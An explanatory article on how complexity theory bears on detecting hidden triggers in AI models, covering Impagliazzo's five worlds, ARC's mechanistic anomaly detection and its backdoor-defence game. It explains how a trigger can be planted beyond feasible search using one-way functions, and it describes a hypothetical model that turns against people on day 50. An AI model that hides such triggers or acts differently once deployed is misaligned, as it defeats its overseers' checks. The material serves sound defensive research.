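# Which complexity-theoretic worlds make hidden bad behaviour in AI models detectable

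## What are the five worlds, and why do they matter for checking AI models?

An AI model can behave well on every test its developers run and still behave badly on one input in a trillion. Whether anyone could find such an input, or prove that none exists, depends partly on open questions in computational complexity theory, the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possible answers into five "worlds", and nobody has yet proved which one is real. At one extreme, a fast program could find hidden bad behaviour in any model, while at the other, a model's builder can hide bad behaviour where no feasible search will find it.

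Here, a model is a trained neural network treated as a fixed program whose full description the checker can read. A trigger is an input on which the model behaves badly, although it behaves well on almost all others. Some triggers are planted by someone who knows them, while others are natural, meaning that they arise in training and nobody knows them.

Random testing is unlikely to find rare triggers. If one input in a trillion is a trigger, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one. Reading the code may not reveal the trigger either. Suppose a program reads two whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them, and misbehaves if the product equals a particular 600-digit number N written in its code. A reader can see the check and can quickly test whether N is prime, which settles whether a trigger exists. But finding the trigger requires factoring N, and nobody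 has published a fast way to do that. A neural network is harder to read than this program, because none of the calculations in its billions of weights is labelled as a check.

### The diamond in the vault

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed monitoring how a model arrives at its outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the running example of a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict footage of a diamond sitting safely in place because the diamond is safe, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or swap in a fake between two frames of video.

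ARC proposes collecting cases in which the diamond really stayed put and working out why the model predicts a diamond in them. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new input comes in, the detector checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. The explanation fails for the robber's fake because the arrangement of atoms changed, even though every pixel looks right. This method is called mechanistic anomaly detection. It flags an input when the model's output arises by a different mechanism from the one that explains its usual behaviour. A mechanism is the way the model's internal computation produces an output. This definition is still informal, and ARC wrote in 2022 that it had no adequate account of what an explanation is.

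Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, compared the idea with quality control in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory can reject any widget whose measurements are far from normal without knowing what makes a widget bad. An AI's harm may not show up in measurements, because the AI could hack every camera and heartbeat sensor, so Xu wants to look for anomalies in the AI's reasoning. In one example from the interview, an AI checks each day whether day 50 has come, and turns against people if it has. Its developers train it up to day 40 and deploy it until day 60. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the step "this check always comes out the same way". That step fails on day 50, so a detector can raise the alarm without knowing what the AI is about to do.

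The weak point is false alarms. Xu conceded that when a model first processes the date 2024 after deployment, something that was constant in training has also changed. ARC similarly worries that if the vault's training data includes no attempted robberies, a clever new way of defending the diamond may look as abnormal as tampering.

Even so, ARC expects this to be much easier than inspecting a model "at rest", with no attack to look at. A detector that watches inputs arrive only has to recognise a suspicious input, while a checker who has only the model must first find one. Complexity theory measures how hard such searches are.

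### P, NP and what "hard" means

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) gives the example "Does this list have duplicates?" An algorithm can answer this by comparing every pair of entries, which takes on the order of n² steps for a list of length n.

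NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes answer has a proof that an efficient algorithm can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The employee can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all. Theorists call these problems NP-complete. Such an algorithm exists if and only if P = NP, which remains an open question as of December 2026.

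A problem is in coNP if its no answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. One example is "Is this logical formula false however one sets its variables?" A single setting that makes the formula true proves the answer is no, but a proof of yes must rule out every setting. Similarly, a single trigger disproves the claim that a model has none, but a proof of the claim must rule out every possible trigger.

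P and NP concern the worst case, so a guarantee must hold for every instance, including one that an adversary chose. An average-case guarantee need only hold for most instances drawn from a stated distribution. An algorithm can perform very differently under the two standards. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, describe an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. At n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ steps on the exceptional input and 10,000 on any other. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but a user who draws inputs at random is very unlikely to draw the slow one.

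Average-case difficulty is defined over a distribution of inputs, and the theory considers only samplable distributions, which are those an efficient random process can draw from. Picking two random primes and multiplying them is such a process. So is a training run of feasible length that starts from random weights, so the models it produces also form a samplable distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that if NP problems were easy on average over every distribution, P would equal NP, so without the restriction the average case would be no different from the worst case. They add that any distribution occurring in nature is arguably samplable.

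A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. More exactly, if someone picks a random x and publishes f(x), no efficient algorithm can find any x′ with f(x′) = f(x), except with negligible probability. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, and *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) uses it too. It is only a candidate because nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

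### The five worlds and the unhappy Professor Grouse

The five worlds differ in how many of these four statements are true: P differs from NP; some NP problem is hard on average over a samplable distribution; one-way functions exist; and public-key cryptography is possible, meaning that two strangers can agree on a secret over a channel that everyone can overhear. Each statement follows from the next, so if one is true, all the earlier ones are too. Nobody knows how to prove any of the reverse implications.

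| World | P ≠ NP | NP hard on average | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) extends an old anecdote to show what life in each world would be like. A schoolteacher, whom Impagliazzo names Professor Grouse, told a class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss did it at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, Grouse is obsessed with revenge and wants to humiliate him with a problem Gauss cannot solve. Because Grouse must later show the class an answer, he can only use problems whose solutions are short and easy to verify, which are the problems in NP.

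Grouse cannot stump Gauss in Algorithmica, where P equals NP or something nearly as good holds, such as fast randomised algorithms for NP problems. Gauss can turn the method for verifying a solution into a method for finding one. The same technique breaks every code and would let a computer find a proof of any theorem in time roughly proportional to the proof's length.

In Heuristica, there are problems that Gauss cannot solve, but finding one is itself intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes more than a month. Grouse's advantage is never more than a polynomial factor.

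"Easy on average" can mean two things here. An errorless heuristic takes an instance and an allowance δ and runs in time polynomial in the instance's length and 1/δ. It is never wrong, but it may answer "don't know" on a fraction δ of instances. An error-prone heuristic always answers, but may be wrong on that fraction. A checker who gets "don't know" about a model can refuse to deploy it, but gets no warning when an error-prone heuristic wrongly clears one. Impagliazzo did not know whether the two readings are equivalent. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) states Heuristica's condition in the errorless form.

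Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds. Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either, because Pessiland has no one-way functions. If Grouse had an efficient procedure that turned random coin flips into a puzzle together with its answer, Gauss could invert the function that maps the coin flips to the puzzle alone. He would recover coin flips that produce the same puzzle, rerun the procedure and read off an answer. A source of hard puzzles with known answers would therefore be a one-way function. *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo*, a set of lecture notes by Andrews (2011), shows the converse, that a one-way function yields hard puzzles whose setter knows the answer.

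Minicrypt is the first world where Grouse wins. He picks x in private, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and asks the class for any x′ with f(x′) = y. He knows an answer, but Gauss cannot find one. People in Minicrypt can sign messages electronically, but two people can talk privately over an open line only if they already share a little secret information.

Cryptomania removes that last limit. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and agree on a problem whose answer they both know, but which Gauss cannot solve even though he hears every word. Grouse could do the same with every other pupil, so that only Gauss lacks the answers.

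### Why a trigger is a puzzle

The story carries over to AI because finding a trigger, an input on which the model behaves badly, is a puzzle with the form of an NP problem. A checker can verify a proposed trigger by running the model once and checking the output. This follows from the definitions if the model runs in a feasible number of steps and some fast test recognises bad behaviour in the output. Any model in use meets the first condition, but the second is more doubtful. In Xu's scenario of hacked cameras and sensors, no such test exists, so even someone who has a trigger can't efficiently verify that it is one.

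Where the assumptions hold, the checker corresponds to Gauss. Grouse corresponds to an adversary who plants a trigger, or to an ordinary training run that leaves a natural one. The worlds then differ in which of the two, if either, can produce a puzzle that the checker cannot solve.

In Algorithmica, nobody can build a model whose trigger a checker cannot find. In Heuristica such models exist, but an efficient process rarely produces one, so the danger comes from someone who spends great effort choosing one. In Pessiland, training might produce models whose triggers no checker can find, but anyone who efficiently builds models with triggers they know cannot keep those triggers hidden, at least in typical cases. One-way functions exist in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, which makes it straightforward to plant a hidden trigger. The adversary picks x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and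 builds a model that misbehaves on exactly the inputs that f maps to y. The checker can read f and y off the model but still cannot feasibly find a trigger.

### What the scheme leaves out

Impagliazzo deliberately set aside several questions, including whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useful. Even small exponents matter for a model with a trillion weights, where n² is 10²⁴ steps and n³ is 10³⁶. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would finish the quadratic check in under three hours and the cubic one in about 300 million years. Both checks run in polynomial time, so a theorem guaranteeing only "a polynomial-time checker" would cover either.

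He also left open whether the definitions refer to deterministic, randomised or quantum computers, and he assumed that people know any fast algorithm that exists. He ignored the possibility that problems are easy at some input lengths and hard at others. If they are, progress in computing would keep "bouncing us from world to world" as it brought longer inputs within reach. This possibility also matters in practice, because a checker faces models of particular sizes.

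In *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024), Fortnow observed that people now solve many of the NP problems that come up in practice, while cryptography remains unbroken. This situation resembles both Heuristica and Cryptomania, but by definition the two cannot hold at once, because cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. None of the five worlds describes it, and Fortnow calls it Optiland. By November 2026, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he was asking what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means.

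A theoretical advance can also make no difference in practice. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the search method that practical solvers already use.

Cryptomania guarantees only that some puzzles are hard, so a checker could still do well on the networks companies actually train. The algorithm that shows we live in Algorithmica could also be too slow for anyone to run.

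## What exactly must a detector do, and how hard is it in the worst case?

Detecting hidden bad behaviour can mean any of four tasks. A checker might look for a trigger (trigger search), try to prove that there is none (certification), estimate how often the model misbehaves on a given distribution of inputs (probability estimation), or judge whether the current input is a trigger (runtime detection). These tasks are not equally hard, and a checker can sometimes do one but not another.

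Every task except runtime detection becomes a standard problem in complexity theory once the checker has a fast test for bad outputs. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the test is a second program C, a "catastrophe detector", which reads the output of the model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Running M and then C amounts to a single circuit, C(M(x)), which takes an input x and returns one bit. The triggers are the inputs for which it returns 1. ARC suggests building C from a team of language models that investigate each output, but concedes that a smarter M might fool them. The results below assume that nothing fools C.

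### The four tasks

Trigger search is an NP search problem, since proposed triggers are easy to check. Deciding whether a model has a trigger is NP-complete, which we can show by reduction from circuit satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit φ output 1. Given φ, we can build a model that reads a string x and 40 extra bits. It prints something bad if φ(x) = 1 and the extra bits are all zero, and prints "hello" otherwise. This model has a trigger exactly when φ is satisfiable, so a fast way to decide whether models have triggers would solve circuit satisfiability, and therefore every problem in NP, quickly too. Because of the extra bits, at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, can be a trigger, so it doesn't help the checker to know in advance that the model behaves well almost everywhere.

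A checker who could always decide whether a model has a trigger could also find one. The checker fixes the first bit of the input to 0 and asks whether the restricted model still has a trigger. If it does, the checker keeps the 0, and if not, switches to 1. Repeating this for each bit of an n-bit input takes about n questions. The search requires answers about restricted versions of the model as well as the original. For the earlier example of a program that misbehaves when two numbers multiply to N, a primality test can decide whether a trigger exists. It can't be used to find the trigger, which means factoring N, because it can't answer the restricted questions, such as whether N has a factor below some bound.

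By the same construction, certifying that a model has no trigger is coNP-complete. Ideally, a developer would give a regulator a short proof of safety that the regulator could check quickly. If every trigger-free model had such a proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Particular models can still have short proofs, such as a model that can only print "yes" or "no" when neither output is harmful.

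For probability estimation, if the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, the failure rate is the number of triggers divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly means counting the triggers. For any other samplable distribution, it means counting the sequences of coin flips that lead the sampler to a trigger. Such counting problems make up the class #P, and this one is #P-complete. It is at least as hard as the yes-or-no form of trigger search, because an exact count shows whether the number of triggers is zero.

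A rough estimate is easier. Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that a randomised algorithm can estimate such a count to within a constant factor in polynomial time if it has an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. One such algorithm removes about half the triggers at random in each round. It picks a random set of input bits and flips a coin, then keeps only the remaining triggers with an even number of 1s among those bits if the coin lands heads, or an odd number if it lands tails. After each round, it uses the oracle to check whether any triggers are left. If the last ones disappear after about 30 rounds, there were roughly 2³⁰ of them. To sharpen the estimate, the algorithm can be applied to a combined model that takes k separate inputs and fails exactly when all of them are triggers. The combined model's count is the original count to the power k, so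 taking the k-th root of the estimate reduces a factor-of-8 error to a factor of the k-th root of 8.

Runtime detection has no settled complexity class because the problem has not been fully defined. If C is reliable, the task is trivial, since the detector can run the model, apply C and block the output if it is bad. The task is harder when a bad output looks good, for example when a robber feeds fake footage to a vault's cameras. The detector must then judge the mechanism that produced the output, and nobody has a formal definition of a mechanism. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that follow from a model's structure rather than from samples. It has, however, turned part of the task into an attacker-defender game with precise rules.

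### What plain testing can rule out

Random testing needs no NP oracle, but it is unlikely to find failures that are rare relative to the number of tests. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a failure rate above p at 95% confidence, a tester needs this probability to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion therefore takes about three billion tests with no failures. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research (Hilton, 2025), uses a budget of a billion runs as an example. With that budget, a tester would miss a one-in-a-billion failure about 37% of the time.

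No number of clean tests can rule out every hidden trigger, because n clean tests are consistent with any failure rate below about 3/n. If the trigger is a particular string of 20 lowercase letters, it appears once in about 2 × 10²⁸ random strings of that length. At a billion tests a second, a tester would need around 600 billion years to find it.

These figures also assume that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the model sees in use. Hilton worries about rare failures mainly because they can become common when the distribution shifts. In the talk's example, which resembles Xu's day-50 case, a model behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could feed it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice that the details don't fit together. Hilton suggests randomising the details the tester is unsure of, such as the president's name,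 so that a small fraction of the fakes are convincing, and then estimating how often the model fails on that distribution. The tester then doesn't have to produce a specific input that triggers the failure, but the estimator must detect very small probabilities, which is why ARC is looking for estimators that beat sampling.

### Neural networks are no easier than circuits

The hardness proof above used an arbitrary circuit, but a real neural network might be easier to check. Researchers in network verification, a field older than large language models, study whether any input in an allowed set produces an output in an unsafe set, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a richer language for such properties. This language can express, for example, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or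 that a small network always agrees with the larger one it replaces, but nobody knows how to express "the model never deceives its user" in it.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that the basic question is NP-complete for networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the offending input as the evidence. But inputs are real numbers, which can have endless digits, so the evidence might be too long to check. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which off. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so finding an input that fits the list is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

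The problem is tractable when there are few ReLUs, because a checker can try every possible list. With k ReLUs there are 2ᵏ lists, each requiring one linear program, so 20 ReLUs require about a million linear programs and 100 require about 10³⁰.

To show that the problem is hard, the proof builds logic gates out of ReLUs and connects them into a network that computes a logical formula. Each input must act as a true-or-false variable, so the network needs a component that accepts only 0 and 1. The component in the 2017 proof also accepted other values, so Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

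Restricting the shape of the network hardly makes the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), it is also NP-complete for networks with four inputs and a width of only four units, provided they can be deep. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem remains in NP when other piecewise linear units replace the ReLUs.

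The length of the input matters more. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study an idealised version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any input, which is trigger search if "accept" means "misbehave". If inputs can have any length, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Theorists have proved that EXPSPACE is larger than P, so no efficient algorithm for this version exists in any of the five worlds, even Algorithmica. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can implement an enormous counter, and its shortest trigger can be doubly exponentially long. For transformers that have a decoder as well as an encoder, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all formal reasoning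 problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them.

Real models have a maximum input length. If that limit also bounds the model's running time, and the checker may take time polynomial in the limit, trigger search is back in NP.

### Questions about a network's insides

A checker might hope to avoid searching through inputs by finding the part of the network that produces a behaviour. Interpretability researchers call this part a circuit, but "circuit" already means the whole model here, so "subnetwork" is clearer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out the complexity of many queries about subnetworks in multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of standard transformers. The table gives a selection.

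| Query | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most k neurons reproduce the model's output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such sets of neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can switching off at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activity of at most k neurons from another input also carry over its output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
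| Does the output survive switching off any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial time | open |
| Which neurons reproduce the output, and which one of them breaks it if removed? | polynomial time | open |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Here the choice is a set of neurons and the cases are all possible inputs. Checking a proposed set is a coNP problem, so finding one that works involves one hard search inside another. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a subnetwork matches the model on test inputs but fails on others.

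Most of these queries stay hard even when the network's depth, the size of its weights and several other features are all small. This depends on a further conjecture about a class called W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that conjecture, so the hypothesis's refutation in October 2026 removed one reason to believe the conjecture, which may still be true. Some restrictions do help. For example, if the set of neurons that might fail is small, a checker can test every combination of failures on a given input.

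The last query in the table is easy because it requires only one neuron to be indispensable. The full network reproduces the output and an empty one does not, so if neurons are removed one by one in any order, some removal must break the behaviour. For a network with a million neurons, binary search finds such a removal in about 20 checks, though the resulting subnetwork may contain many useless neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares this with finding a subnetwork in which every neuron is indispensable. Its algorithm for that task needs a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size, which is something like a trillion for the same network. If the subnetwork must match the model across a whole region of inputs, each check is also a network verification problem. Hadad and colleagues ran such checks on standard vision models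 and obtained subnetworks with proven guarantees, whereas infinitesimal changes to the input could break the subnetworks found by sampling.

Even checking whether a single input matters can be hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when a system can stop reading one of its inputs without changing any decision. For a system given as a circuit, checking this is coNP-complete, since the input might matter only in some rare combination with the others. If some combinations can never occur, choosing which inputs to keep within a set limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

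Simas also gives an example where the system's structure makes the check feasible. A classifier of handwritten digits reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas could establish this without running the classifier on every image because it is built from a decision tree, which divides the possible images into boxes with one prediction each, so it was enough to compare pairs of boxes.

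Large language models lack such convenient structure, and existing tools are far from certifying a whole one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify the simplified stand-ins that researchers train to imitate individual layers and then read for human-understandable features. They worked layer by layer because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Replacing one word with a synonym often changed which features were most active. In GPT-2, the overlap between the top 20 features before and after fell as low as 0.27, where 1 means identical. This instability comes partly from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of these rewordings. Special training lowered the proven limit on the stand-in's error by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain. A runtime detector that identified mechanisms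 by these features could therefore raise a false alarm when a word is replaced with a synonym.

### Where the model comes from

If P ≠ NP, every fast method for trigger search fails on some models. How much this matters depends on how the model is chosen. Its weights might be drawn at random from a simple distribution, without training. It might be the output of a known, efficient training process, as is usual when a developer checks its own model. Or an adversary who knows the detector might choose the model to defeat it.

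Worst-case hardness rules out reliable detection only when an adversary chooses the model. It implies that every efficient detector misses the trigger in some models, and an adversary with unlimited time can search for one of them. An adversary with limited time may be unable to find such a model, so detection may still be possible in that case. An adversary who wants to use the trigger must also know what it is.

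NP-completeness does not settle how hard detection is for random or trained models. The proofs use networks built gate by gate from logical formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks. Nobody has derived average-case hardness from P ≠ NP, and Bogdanov and Trevisan describe evidence that one broad family of proof techniques cannot do it. The difficulty of random logical formulas seems to depend on how many conditions they contain. Researchers believe that some of these formulas are hard, but even this has not been proved.

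If any NP problem is hard on average over some samplable distribution, then every NP-complete problem is hard on average over some samplable distribution of its own. Applied to trigger search, this means that in Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania some efficient process produces models whose triggers are hard to find. But Bogdanov and Trevisan call the resulting distributions very unnatural, and this argument gives no reason to think they resemble the distribution of models that come from training.

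Adolfi and colleagues take the worst case more seriously as a guide to practice. They allow that trained networks might have internal structure that makes their queries easy, but say the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree or find subnetworks that don't match the model. These failures are evidence only about today's methods, and better ones might succeed on the same networks. Adolfi and colleagues themselves suggest translating the NP-complete queries into logical formulas and giving them to satisfiability solvers, programs that often work well in practice despite the worst case.

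ARC makes the same distinction in its research goals. Its main conjecture about estimating a model's behaviour is only that a helpful explanation exists for every setting of the weights, including the worst. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", covers weights that a training algorithm produces from a random seed, and requires a second algorithm to find the explanation from the same seed in about the time that training took.

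## When can a suspicious input be caught as it arrives?

Runtime detection is a well-defined problem only once we specify what an attacker may do and what the detector can see. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) specifies both in a game where an attacker plants a trigger in a function and a defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. The defender only has to notice that the function's answer on this input differs from the original function's answer, and doesn't need to test whether the output is harmful.

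### The rules of the game

Both players know the class of functions in play, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves, or all neural networks of a certain shape. Each function reads n bits and returns a single bit. A language model returns far more than that, but ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post, suggests imagining that the defender reads the model's output one bit at a time. The game has four moves:

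1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f\* and x\*. The defender must say which it was.

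The defender can read the full description of the function they receive and can draw further inputs from D, but never sees the other function. If the attacker breaks the rule in move 3, the defender automatically wins on tails. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has some method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

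ARC lets the attacker choose f and D. It assumes this worst case because, in its view, nobody can say much in advance about what a well-behaved model looks like.

### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would generally be impossible. The attacker would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could not tell whether it had the original or the altered one.

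Drawing the trigger at random is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, which return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose inputs are uniformly random strings of 40 bits. An attacker who already knows x\* can let f be the function that marks x\*, and let f\* be the function that marks some other random string. This removes an existing trigger instead of planting a new one, and the two functions disagree on only two inputs out of about a trillion. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender receives a function that marks one random string, together with an unrelated random string, so no method does better than guessing.

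This trick fails in the real game because the attacker must commit to f, which marks some string a, before the referee draws x\*. That x\* is almost certainly not a, so f returns 0 on it. The only function in the class that returns 1 on x\* is the one that marks it. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the function returns 1 on their input. If the function is unaltered, this gives a false alarm about once in a trillion games.

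### Retraining and voting

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Indicator functions have dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two different inputs. Straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side have dimension 3. In n-dimensional space, such linear rules have VC dimension n + 1 (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

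Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest possible error is proportional to dε, up to the 50% error of guessing. The defender can therefore be highly confident exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender draws a batch of fresh inputs from D, labels them by running the function, and uses these examples to predict the label at the suspect input. A mismatch between the prediction and the function's actual answer is the sign of a trigger. If the function is f, the two usually match. If it is f\*, a small enough batch probably contains no input on which f and f\* disagree, so its labels match f's. The prediction is then an estimate of f(x\*), while f\*(x\*) is the opposite bit.

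David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a predictor in 1994 that uses m − 1 examples and errs with probability at most d/m, so larger batches give better predictions. But larger batches are also more likely to include an input on which f and f\* disagree, so Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), which gives each batch at most a one-in-five chance of containing one. The defender then repeats the procedure with fresh batches and takes a majority vote, which makes it very unlikely that batches containing such inputs decide the result.

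The predictor's own errors remain after voting, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any batch. These errors cause a false alarm with probability at most 2d/m and a missed trigger with probability at most 4d/m. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so their average probability is at most 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

Suppose the class has VC dimension 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each vote can then use about 200,000 examples. The defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time and misses at most 2% of triggers, for an overall error near 1.5%. Taking 2,000 votes reduces the added risk from contaminated batches to less than one in ten thousand. Those votes use 400 million examples in total, and f and f\* may disagree on up to about 400 of them. The defender can't tell which ones, and a single predictor trained on all the examples might learn the altered behaviour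 from them. Because each batch is small, most votes use none of these inputs.

The proof that no defender can do fundamentally better uses a set of d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker assigns probability ε to each of d − 1 of them and the remaining probability to the last one. They label the d − 1 inputs at random to get f, and if the trigger is one of these, they flip its label to get f\*. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so when one of the d − 1 inputs comes up, the defender can only guess. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, this happens in about 0.1% of games and lowers the defender's confidence by only 0.05 percentage points. If ε is one in 999, it happens in every game, and the defender does no better than a coin flip.

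Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, an adversary corrupts a fraction η of a learner's training examples to cause a mistake on one chosen input, and the best error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. The attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game has more freedom, because they can rewrite the function directly.

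The defender can also recover the normal answer without retraining. They pick a random function from the class, strongly favouring functions that rarely disagree with the one they received, and raise the alarm if the two disagree on the suspect input. This works because f and f\* are so close that they have nearly the same neighbours, and these neighbours mostly agree with f at the trigger. The error bound is slightly worse, proportional to dε log(1/dε), but the method needs only one draw instead of many rounds of retraining. Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising than retraining for real models. A defender might approximate it by adding random noise to the model's weights, which takes much less computation than training a new model from scratch.

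### When the defender has limited time

The 1994 predictor takes exponential time, so the theorem does not give a practical detector. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ can win with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below some threshold. The threshold must be one over a polynomial in n and 1/δ. The definition needs a threshold because even a defender with unlimited time loses when ε is too large.

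They prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. "Learnable" here means learnable in the standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. For every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, a learner that sees random labelled examples must, with high probability, output a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new inputs from the same distribution. The defender replaces the slow predictor with such a learner and otherwise votes as before.

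Rules of the form "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0 and …" are a simple case. The learner starts with every possible condition on its list and crosses off any condition that some positive example violates. If inputs have 100 bits, the general bound in Servedio's survey implies that about 140,000 examples are enough to bring both the error and the chance of failure below one in 1,200. With these figures, the proof gives a defender who wins 99% of games with about 920 votes, as long as ε is below roughly one in 700,000. Fast learners also exist for linear threshold rules and for parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd or even, so both classes are efficiently defendable too.

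Neural networks are closer to general circuits, for which the difficulty is computational. Servedio explains that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any circuit of polynomial size, but finding a circuit that fits the examples can be very hard. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender exists for such circuits.

Defence can be possible even when learning is not. Christiano and colleagues show this with a random oracle, an imaginary table of random bits that any program can consult. Each function in their class has a secret n-bit key and reads its answers from that key's part of the table. A fast learner can't find the key among 2ⁿ possibilities, and without it the answers look random. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f\* to choose, and the defender wins by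 never raising the alarm.

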